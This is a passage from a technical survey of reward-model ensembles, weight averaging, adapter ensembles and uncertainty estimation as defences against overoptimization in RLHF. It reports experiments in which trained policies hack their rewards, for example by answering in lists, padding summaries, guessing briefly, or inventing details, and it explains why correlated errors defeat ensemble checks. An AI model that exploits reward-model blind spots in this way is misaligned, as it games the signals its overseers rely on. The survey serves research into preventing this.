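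The condition that errors cancel on average excludes any mistake that every training run tends to make. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work and did not test ensembles experimentally.

### Ensembles judged by a gold model

Coste, Anwar and colleagues ran the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimization in language models, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 1.4 billion, and proxy reward models of 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The five proxies in each ensemble started from the same pretrained network and used the same training data, differing only in the random starting values of the scoring head and the order of the data.

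To imitate human disagreement, the researchers also ran the experiment with 25% of the gold model's labels reversed. This made overoptimization much easier to see. With clean labels, they had trouble producing it with best-of-n sampling, even with 12,500 samples per prompt.

When 44-million-parameter proxy reward models were trained on noisy labels, best-of-12,500 sampling overoptimized single models and, to some extent, the mean of five models' scores. It did not overoptimize the minimum of the five scores or their penalized mean. All three ways of combining scores raised the final gold score by 70% to 75% over the average for single models, compared with about 30% when the labels were clean.

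These percentages make the improvement look larger than it was, partly because a reward score has no natural zero. In direct comparisons, the gold model rated the ensemble's choice above a single model's about 58% of the time. This rate was almost the same for all three rules, so overoptimization under the mean rule had done little harm by that point.

In reinforcement learning, the choice of rule mattered more. The table shows how often the gold model scored final answers obtained with the ensemble higher than those obtained with single reward models of the same size, when the labels were noisy.

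| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, penalized mean | PPO, mean | PPO, penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Averaging the scores of five of the smallest reward models gave PPO almost no advantage over using one, apparently because the policy could still move toward answers that some members overrated and others did not. With 44-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, the variance among members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the penalized mean.

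Without a KL penalty, using the minimum or the penalized mean of the ensemble's scores reduced overoptimization in PPO but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. Gold scores also stayed stable with this penalty in a longer run of 10,000 steps. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. With an ensemble, developers can therefore use a weaker KL penalty, which leaves the policy more room to improve.

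Coste and colleagues found that increasing the ensemble from three members to four clearly improved results, but going from four to five helped little. Most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well. Ensembles also helped at every reward-model size and amount of training data tested, so their benefit adds to that of a larger model or more comparisons.

It was also hard to pick a good single reward model in advance. In one set of five, the model with the highest loss on held-out comparisons didn't lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did.

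### Twenty-five reward models with the same accuracy

The members of those ensembles all started from the same pretrained network, which may have made their errors similar. An early study by Gleave and Irving (2022) used disagreement within an ensemble to choose which comparisons to collect next. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that this worked no better than choosing at random, and that Gleave and Irving suspected the cause was its members' shared pretraining.

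Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining T5, an older Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The runs differed in their random starting weights and sample of text. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained network five times with different random seeds, which gave the 25 reward models per task and size.

For two of the three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing a conversation helpfully, the reward models learned from human comparisons of answers. The third task was writing news summaries that agree with the article, and its reward models learned from labeled examples of whether one text follows from another.

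The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data but often gave their highest scores to different answers. The table shows how often two 3-billion-parameter models scored the same Reddit summary highest out of n.

| n | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 50% |
| 4 | 62% | 74% | 25% |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 6% |
| 64 | 26% | 43% | 2% |

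When a reward model chose the best of n = 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above an average summary. Models with the same pretraining seed scored the improvement at 1.96 points, and models with other pretraining seeds at 1.68 points, about 76% of the original figure. This share was nearly the same at n = 2. Best-of-n selection consistently overstated the gain in this experiment, but the other models' scores showed no reversal up to n = 64.

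More than half of the exaggeration could be detected only with models that had different pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this affects Anthropic's split-data test, in which both reward models started from networks with the same pretraining data. The test may therefore have understated reward hacking.

The reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on. Every 2,000 training steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per post from the policy and had the reward models rank them. The rankings diverged especially with a weak KL penalty and between reward models with different pretraining seeds. The policy was adapting to the particular reward model that trained it.

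### Pretraining seeds against fine-tuning seeds

The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models, either from five pretraining runs or from five fine-tuning runs on one pretrained network. They evaluated the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human comparisons. The table shows how often this model scored the best-of-n answer higher than one from the starting policy. Each ensemble used the mean of its members' scores, and n was 64 for summaries and 32 for conversations.

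| Task | Size of each reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Conversation | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Conversation | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Conversation | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

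Ensembles of pretraining seeds did best in every row, and ensembles of fine-tuning seeds always beat single models. The choice among the four rules made little difference. The mean was usually the best or close to it, though the more cautious rules did slightly better on summaries with the smallest models.

The table also allows a comparison between ensembles and a single model of similar total size. Five models of 770 million parameters have 3.9 billion in total, somewhat more than one 3-billion-parameter model. On summaries, the ensemble with different pretraining seeds scored 85.0%, close to the large model's 85.3%, while the ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds scored 81.4%. On conversations, the pretraining-seed ensemble was slightly ahead of the large model, and the fine-tuning-seed ensemble was level with it. A developer with enough compute for a larger reward model may therefore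 gain as much from using one as from using an ensemble of smaller ones.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further and exposed larger differences. This table gives the judge's average score for policies trained with the smallest reward models. Scores can be compared only within a task.

| Task | KL penalty coefficient | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
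| Conversation | 0.10 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| Conversation | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Conversation | 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| Summaries | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Summaries | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| Summaries | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

With a strong penalty, the choice of training reward made little difference. With the weakest penalty, every policy got worse, but the policy trained on the pretraining ensemble declined much less than the one trained on a single reward model. The ensemble delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it.

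Results were better with 3-billion-parameter reward models. The ensembles' scores kept rising as the penalty was reduced to the weakest level tested, and the two kinds of ensemble ended with similar scores. On summaries they scored 2.37 and 2.36, compared with 1.73 for a single model. The extra benefit of separate pretraining may therefore shrink as reward models grow, at least in reinforcement learning, although it persisted in best-of-n.

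A judge trained on the same comparisons may share the ensemble's errors. For the largest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2 as a judge, a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Ensembles again did better than single models. But PaLM 2's judgments also showed more reward hacking, as win rates fell when the policies moved further from their starting point. On conversations in best-of-32, the difference between the two kinds of ensemble was not statistically significant.

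### Failures that every member shared

The researchers also found five ways in which the trained policies' answers differed sharply from both the starting policy's answers and the human comparisons. The ensemble prevented none of them. In this analysis, the reward models had 770 million parameters, and the ensemble averaged the scores of five models pretrained with different random seeds.

In conversations, the policy increasingly answered with lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons, so this simple count gives no evidence that people wanted more of them. Yet several reward models independently came to favor lists. After training, lists made up roughly half of the answers from the ensemble's policy and from the policies of three of its members.

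Reddit summaries became about twice as long, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled in length. Training had amplified small differences in the comparisons, where preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more.

For news summaries, the reward models scored agreement with the article, and the policies learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers. Such summaries have fewer chances to contradict the article. Every ensemble member rewarded them, which probably explains why ensembles helped least on this task and why the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well.

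An ensemble can't correct a preference that all its members share, whether it averages their scores, takes the minimum, or penalizes disagreement. When all five reward models overrate a list, even the lowest score is too high, and the scores may be close together. Taking the minimum or penalizing disagreement might then make matters worse by steering the policy away from answers the models disagree on and toward ones they all overrate, though these experiments don't test that directly.

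### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues conclude that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, and prevent it in PPO when combined with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Better ensembles can't explain why Coste and colleagues are more optimistic, because the models in their ensembles differed only in fine-tuning seed, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that kind of ensemble to be weaker.

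The source of the labels is a more likely explanation. In the simulated experiment, the gold model's preferences are correct by definition, and the added errors are random reversals. If the gold model favors long answers, a proxy that learns to do the same is correct, and a longer answer counts as a real improvement. But human comparisons can contain misleading patterns that every ensemble member learns, such as the slight preference for copied text. Comparing the policy's answers with the training data shows how much optimization has amplified these patterns.

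The studies also varied the amount of optimization in different ways. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score during each run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty. Partway through a run, a policy may not yet have learned to produce the answers that the reward model scores highest at that distance from the starting policy, so its gold score can make optimization look safer than it would after more training.

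The studies' numerical results conflict less than their conclusions. In the study with human comparisons, scores from the larger T5 judge also did not decline for pretraining ensembles, except with the smallest reward models. The gold score can stay stable despite widespread reward hacking if the judge shares the preference that the policy exploits.

One sample answer in the simulated study illustrates the risk. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on the penalized mean correctly named Seattle–Tacoma, but placed it about 70 miles east of the city and described it as reachable by ferry. The airport is roughly 14 miles south of downtown. The policy trained on a single reward model repeated itself at length. The ensemble had removed that obvious failure, but the answer was still full of invented detail. The policy was small and may not have learned the facts, and one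 example can't show how common this was.

### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five needs about five times the memory and computation of one reward model each time it scores an answer. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by averaging the reward models' weights instead of their scores. If φ₁, …, φ_M are the weights after M fine-tuning runs, the combined model has the weights

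φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M)/M.

The result is an ordinary reward model, so scoring takes no more compute than with a single one. The developer still has to do M training runs.

Averaging the weights of neural networks usually produces a network that performs badly, because two networks can store the same ability in different weights. It works here because all the runs start from the same pretrained weights and stay close to them. When the weights change only slightly, a network's score changes almost linearly with them, so the score from the average weights is close to the average of the scores. Ramé and colleagues checked that mixing the weights of two reward models gave a model at least as accurate on unfamiliar answers as the average of their accuracies, taken in the same proportion.

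The members must also differ enough to make different errors. The researchers varied the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of the network that training switches off at random). They also started the runs from different points in the supervised training that precedes reward modeling. Averaging several snapshots of a single reward-model run took less compute but gave lower accuracy.

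In summarization experiments, a policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model, by the paper's automated preference measure. The score from a separate control reward model still declined eventually, but it peaked higher and stayed high longer as the number of averaged models rose from 2 to 6 to 10.

Weight averaging may also help with wrong labels. Ramé and colleagues found that separate runs memorize different wrong labels, so averaging the weights weakens the memorized errors, whereas averaging the scores preserves them. The large gains from ensembles under label noise in the simulated study seem to conflict with this, but that study measured how well ensembles choose new answers, not how much they memorize the training set. The plain mean, which averages scores, was also the only ensemble rule in that study that overoptimized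 in best-of-n with noisy labels.

Merging reward models into one has two drawbacks compared with a full ensemble. It doesn't work for networks from separate pretraining runs, and ensembles of those networks gave Eisenstein and colleagues their best results. It also produces only one score, so the developer can't take the minimum score or penalize disagreement between models.

### Small adapters on a shared network

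Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the ensemble members separate but lets them share most of their weights. The pretrained weight matrix W stays fixed, and each member learns a small correction, BA, the product of two narrow matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 8, A and B together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W, so five members add about 2% to the number of entries in W.

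*LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) proposes ensembles of LoRA adapters for language models in general, because holding five large models in memory is often impossible. The paper reports consistent gains in accuracy and in estimates of uncertainty, with almost the same amount of computation as one model. The method clearly saves memory, but once the adapters change the network's internal states, each member has to process the answer separately, so an ensemble that needs every member's score still needs several times the computation of a single model.

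Adapters that share a network may also be too alike. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary adapter ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, and added a term to the training objective to make the adapters differ. The term favors a high ratio of the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) to the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) in the matrix formed by stacking the adapters' A matrices. For two adapters with one row each, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are perpendicular and equally long.

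During reinforcement learning, the reward is the ensemble's mean score minus a multiple of u − ū, where u is the standard deviation of the members' scores and ū is its average over earlier answers. An answer loses reward if the members disagree about it more than usual and gains reward if they disagree less. This adjustment is meant to address a weakness in the KL penalty. When the policy writes a bad answer that it has become less likely to write, the logarithm in the penalty is negative, so the answer earns a bonus.

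Zhai and colleagues report less overoptimization and higher gold scores on summaries and question answering. The question-answering evidence is weaker than it looks, because the gold model had 3 billion parameters and the proxies had 7 billion. The researchers chose this gold model because it was trained on more comparisons, but a smaller gold model may not detect a larger proxy's errors.

An ensemble can use even less computation by sharing the whole network and giving each member only its own scoring head, but this leaves less room for the members to differ. *RewardUQ* includes both this design and adapter ensembles in its framework. In a 2024 comparison, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that adapter ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads.

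### Merging experts into one reward model

A recent method creates the variety inside one network. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, start from a language model and copy each of its feed-forward layers eight times. One copy, the shared expert, processes every token, and a router selects two, four or six of the other seven. After training on human comparisons, the eight copies merge into one layer with the weights

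Θ = 0.75 · Θ₀ + 0.25 · (w₁Θ₁ + … + w₇Θ₇),

where Θ₀ is the shared expert and w₁ to w₇ add up to 1. A short second round of training on 1,000 comparisons sets these seven weights.

Fu and Xue measured the costs for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Training time | Time to score 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 hour | 0.38 seconds |
| Ensemble of four | 4 hours | 1.54 seconds |
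| Merged experts | 2 hours | 0.38 seconds |

They then trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4.1 nano compare the answers. With six active experts during training, the merged model's policy won 36.4% of comparisons with the single model's policy and lost 21.3%. It won 22.0% and lost 17.6% against the policy of a four-model ensemble that used the mean, and the rest were ties. Its leads were larger over the policies of ensembles that used the minimum or the penalized mean. But with four active experts, it won only 11.8% of comparisons with the mean ensemble's policy and lost 17.1%.

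The merged model also received higher scores from a 13-billion-parameter gold model than three averaged models in the style of *WARM* did. But its gold scores still fell after peaking, so some overoptimization remained. The results depended on the weight of the shared expert. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.1 led to clear reward hacking, while raising it to 0.9 gave the lowest final gold score of the four values tested.

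The comparison may be poor evidence about good reward models, because the single model was very weak. It got 44.6% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons right, which is worse than guessing. The mean of four models reached 55.0% and the best merged model 57.6%. Fu and Xue acknowledge that their method still needs testing on larger models.

### Ensembles of current reward models

Published tests of ensembles on current models are hard to find. Fu and Xue's test is recent, but its policies and proxies have at most 1.5 billion parameters. The 2023 study used T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, and the largest proxies in the adapter experiments were 7-billion-parameter models built on Llama 2. None of these experiments shows how much an ensemble of today's best reward models would help a strong policy.

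In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained policies with up to 30 billion parameters on combined rewards, but the rewards measured different things. In one experiment, a model earned one point for solving a mathematics problem and another for a short answer. When trained on the sum, it often wrote a brief guess instead of working through the problem. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 58% when short answers earned the extra point only if they were correct.

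The members of an ensemble are all meant to measure the same quality, so they shouldn't conflict in this way. But training a policy on their mean similarly rewards it for exploiting whichever member is most vulnerable. A current policy might find such a weakness sooner than the small policies in the published tests did.

Developers could now build an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, without pretraining any models themselves, by combining public reward models built on Llama, Qwen and other families. They would first have to put the scores on a common scale. They would also need to check that each member suits the policy, because the *RewardBench 2* experiments suggest that a mismatch can spoil PPO training. Members with different pretraining may still make the same errors, especially if they learned from the same comparisons.

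## Why members of an ensemble make the same mistakes

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab work out how much protection an ensemble gives when its members' errors are correlated and something is searching for high scores.

### What correlation costs

Take one prompt and its possible answers. Reward model j, one of J members, gives an answer the score

r_j = q + e_j,

where q is the answer's true quality and e_j is the model's error. Assume that all scores are on a common scale and that each member's error averages zero over the answers, with variance σ². If ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors, the error ē of the mean score has variance

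Var(ē) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²]/J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The bracketed expression adds the members' own variances to the covariances between them. If the J members' errors are independent, the variance of their average is σ²/J. If the errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), the average has the same variance as a single member, σ².

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of members,

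J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ),

which is how many independent reward models would have an equally accurate average. It can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 2 members | 4 members | 10 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Afrin and Shihab estimated an effective number of about 1.5 for four real reward models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. This implies a correlation of about 0.56 by the formula.

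The estimate is rough because it relies on errors measured against another reward model, built on Llama, whose own errors affect all four measurements in the same way. Suppose the errors of the four members and of this reference model are all independent with variance 1. Each measured error then has variance 2 and each pair has covariance 1, so the correlation appears to be 0.5 and the four members seem equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones. If the reference model instead shared the members' errors, the measurements would miss those errors, as can happen with a gold model.

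### Panels of language models

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the errors of nine general language models against human labels. The models came from seven families and included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were logically related, and 100 people labeled each pair. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. On pairs of answers from RewardBench, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine votes were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones.

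All nine judges were wrong on 51 sentence pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if errors were independent. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli also tried weighting the judges differently, but the stable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

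Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, but the effective number was still only 2.67 on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Larger panels don't help much either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models provided between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on three tasks of this kind.

The errors of newer, more accurate models can be even more correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on the same 400 answer pairs from RewardBench 2.

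| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the fewest effective votes had the most accurate majority. The effective number measures only how redundant the judges are, so a developer who chose a panel by that number alone would pick the wrong one here. Wrong labels may also inflate the correlation among accurate judges. If 4% of the labels were wrong, they would account for about half of the apparent errors of a judge with 92% accuracy, and all three judges would seem to share those errors.

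These judges vote and were not trained specifically as reward models, so the figures may not apply to an ensemble that averages scores.

### Where shared errors come from

One source of shared mistakes is the language model that a reward model starts from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one earlier comparison, a reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues found the same tendencies in the underlying language models, even before instruction tuning, and preference training was slow to remove them. Two members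 built on Gemma are therefore likely to share this bias, while adding one built on Llama should partly offset it.

Ensemble members built on different base models can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs were all between models from different families.

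Ensemble members probably also share mistakes because they are trained on the same comparisons, as with the preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found. The wording of the task can also lead judges to the same answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 errors that one judge made with high confidence. Three language models repeated these errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, where about 121 would be expected. The written criterion may have clearly pointed to one answer while the human label gave another, in which case the judges may have been following the instructions correctly.

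### Disagreement measures only the other errors

A developer might hope to spot bad scores by looking for disagreement among the members. To see why this can fail, split each error into a part c that all members share and a part u_j that belongs to member j alone. If these parts are independent, then

Var(ē) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for an answer. The shared part c moves all the scores together, so it doesn't affect disagreement at all. The table compares two invented ensembles of four, in which every member has the same total error variance of 1.

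| Ensemble | Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of the mean | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly separate errors | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.675 |
| Mostly shared errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

The ensemble with a ninth of the disagreement has nearly three times the error variance.

Low disagreement doesn't prove that an ensemble has scored a single answer accurately. The squared error of the mean score equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores. This identity dates from 1995, and *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) restates it. If three members score an answer 2, 3 and 4, their disagreement is 0.67 whether the answer's true quality is 3, which matches the mean, or 1, which is two points below it.

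### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores, however clever, can determine the shared error without further assumptions. Choose any function h that assigns a number to each answer and averages zero over the answers. Now suppose that the true quality is q + h instead of q, and that each member's error is e_j − h instead of e_j. Every score is unchanged, because

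(q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j.

The members still disagree by the same amount, but the error of their mean score is now ē − h. Since h could be almost anything, the same scores are consistent with very different shared errors.

For example, suppose three reward models score a plain answer and a list. The following table gives three explanations of the same scores.

| | Plain answer | List |
|---|---|---|
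| Observed scores | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Errors if true qualities are 2 and 4 | −1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Errors if true qualities are 3 and 3 | −2, −1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Errors if true qualities are 4 and 2 | −3, −2, −1 | 3, 2, 1 |

The list might be better, equally good or worse. Scoring more answers doesn't settle which, because h can apply to all lists. Adding members doesn't settle it either, because they might share the same preference.

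### How search exposes the remaining error

A shared error matters more when a developer selects answers for their high scores. Afrin and Shihab consider best-of-n sampling with the ensemble's mean score. They prove that the score of the chosen answer exceeds its true quality, on average, by at most

√(2v log n),

where v limits the spread of ē. The result requires the errors to average zero and to have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance v. The n errors don't have to be independent of one another.

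The proof shows that the largest of the n errors is on average at most (log n)/λ + λv/2 for any positive λ. The smallest value of this bound is √(2v log n). A worse answer wins only if its error exceeds the truly best answer's error by at least the difference in quality. The two errors can lie at opposite extremes, so the bound on the average quality lost by not choosing the best answer is twice as large, or 2√(2v log n).

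If the errors do follow bell curves, v is σ² divided by the effective number of members. The bound for an ensemble then reaches the single-model bound at n = 16 only when n is 16 raised to the power of that effective number. That is about 65,000 samples (16⁴) for four independent members, but only about 84 (16^1.6) for four members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

The assumptions exclude some of the worst cases. A rare kind of answer that every member greatly overrates can give the errors a heavy tail while barely affecting their variance. Correlations between pairs of members are also not enough to determine how often all of them fail together. If three judges are each wrong half the time, and any two of them err independently, all three could be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed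 on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.

The bound still holds when a search adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors keep averaging zero and v remains valid at every step. Reinforcement learning may break this condition by moving the policy toward answers that all members overrate.

### A test on mathematics problems

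Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles on 320 prompts from GSM8K, a set of school math problems whose answers can be checked exactly. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each prompt. The researchers tried all 31 combinations of five small reward models. They used 200 prompts to fit and check their methods and the other 120 for the final results.

Averaging all five models' scores reduced the inflation of the chosen answer's score by 0.107 compared with the average single model, on a scale where a correct answer has quality 1 and a wrong one 0. The share of chosen answers that were correct rose by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), so averaging helped much less with finding correct answers than with reducing inflation.

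No other way of combining the scores was reliably better than the plain mean at picking correct answers. With all five reward models, the mean picked a correct answer for 12 of the 120 test prompts, although 44 prompts had at least one to choose from. The minimum, a penalized mean and a rule that weighted members by their error correlations each picked a correct answer for 13. The best single model, chosen without using the test prompts, did so for 9. These differences are too small to rank the methods.

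The experiment covers one task. Only 3% of the generator's answers were correct, so a few lucky choices could noticeably change the results. Three of the five reward models were versions of DeBERTa, which limits how much the ensemble's members could differ.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to get a usable guarantee from their theory by estimating v from 80 prompts. The guarantee was valid but useless in all 855 settings. It couldn't rule out the largest possible loss of quality, because the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61 while the typical estimate of v was 0.017. They estimate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs of answers.

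### Evidence from outside the ensemble

One way around the proof is to make assumptions about the errors. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) assumes that classifiers' errors are independent given the true answer, which rules out shared errors. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) allows shared errors and separates them from quality by assuming that quality is the strongest influence common to all the judges. It reduced error by up to 26.8% on public benchmarks, but did no better than the plain mean in Afrin and Shihab's test. Its assumption is least safe after heavy optimization, when the remaining answers may differ little in quality but greatly in a feature that all members overrate. The method could then mistake that feature for quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is in doubt.

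Asking people to compare the two answers in the list example would distinguish between the three explanations. A modest number of human labels can reveal a large shared error if the developer knows where to look. If an ensemble prefers lists in 80% of otherwise similar pairs and people prefer them in 50%, 100 human judgments would be enough to detect the difference. The answers should come from the optimized policy. But people can make the same mistakes as the reward models, such as preferring answers with invented web links, so some errors call for careful checking instead of more labels.

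Exact checks avoid this problem where they exist. A program can compare a mathematical result with the known answer or run tests on code, though it can't check whether advice is tactful.

When there isn't enough of either, two imperfect sets of reference scores can work better than one. Let ē be the ensemble's error, and let a₁ and a₂ be the errors in the two reference sets. The ensemble's scores then differ from the reference scores by ē − a₁ and ē − a₂. If the three errors are uncorrelated and average zero, the product of these differences averages exactly Var(ē). In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab with a true variance of 0.625, one noisy reference set gave an estimate of 1.626, while two gave 0.623.

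The yardsticks used to evaluate an ensemble must make errors unrelated to each other's and to the ensemble's. Using two more reward models can't guarantee this, and an exact check paired with a learned judge is more credible. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as yardsticks and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where exact checks are least available. On those prompts, the two models tended slightly to rank answers in opposite orders.

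## Experiments with reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

A reward model can give each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. Training can then treat a high score differently depending on how wide its range is. The spread of scores across an ensemble of reward models can set the width of the range, but several other methods take less compute and need only one network.

### From a score to a range

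If r is an answer's predicted score and u is the estimated uncertainty, the score's range runs from r − cu to r + cu, where the developer chooses c. *RewardUQ* turns these ranges into a range of preference probabilities by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the top of one answer's range and the bottom of the other's. Suppose answer A scores 2 ± 0.5 and answer B scores 1 ± 1. The scores alone give a 73% chance that people prefer A. With the ranges included, the chance could be anywhere from σ(1.5 − 2) = 38% to σ(2.5 − 0) = 92%, where σ is the logistic function, so it's unclear which answer is better.

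The most common way to use the uncertainty estimate u in training is to subtract a penalty from the predicted reward r, so that the policy trains on r − λu or r − λu². Other methods discard uncertain cases, which avoids rewarding errors but also gives the policy no feedback on unfamiliar answers. A developer can also pass uncertain cases to a stronger judge. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) cites a method by Xu and colleagues that uses a stronger language model for this. Using a stronger judge costs more, and it helps only if the judge doesn't make the same mistake as the reward model.

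All of these uses require u to be high where r is wrong.

### Lack of data and disagreement among people

A reward model can be uncertain because people disagree or because it has too little relevant training data. If a thousand people compare two jokes and split evenly, the right prediction is 50%, and more labels won't change it. If the answers are poems in a language missing from the training data, the model may also predict 50%, but a few hundred labels could change that prediction substantially. Researchers call the uncertainty about the jokes aleatoric and the uncertainty about the poems epistemic. The Bradley–Terry probability is the same in both cases, so the model needs a separate estimate to tell them apart.

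| Estimator | Source of u | What it mainly captures |
|---|---|---|
| Several scoring heads on one frozen network | Spread of the heads' scores | Lack of data |
| Several adapters | Spread of the adapters' scores | Lack of data |
| Dropout | Spread over random deletions | Lack of data |
| Bayesian last layer | A formula based on the training comparisons | Lack of data |
| Predicted mean and variance | A second output of the network | Disagreement and noise |

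*RewardUQ* penalizes each scoring head for moving far from its random starting weights, to stop the heads from becoming identical. It also uses Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty to keep the heads' scores near a common zero. With dropout, the developer scores an answer many times, switching off a different random part of the network each time. *RewardUQ* applies dropout to a DPO-trained policy, so the scores are implicit rewards.

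A Bayesian last layer treats the weights θ of the scoring head as unknown. The score is θᵀz, where z is the network's internal state for the answer. Before training, each weight has a bell curve with variance 1/λ. Every comparison then adds information about the direction in which its two answers differ:

H = λI + sum of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ, and u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

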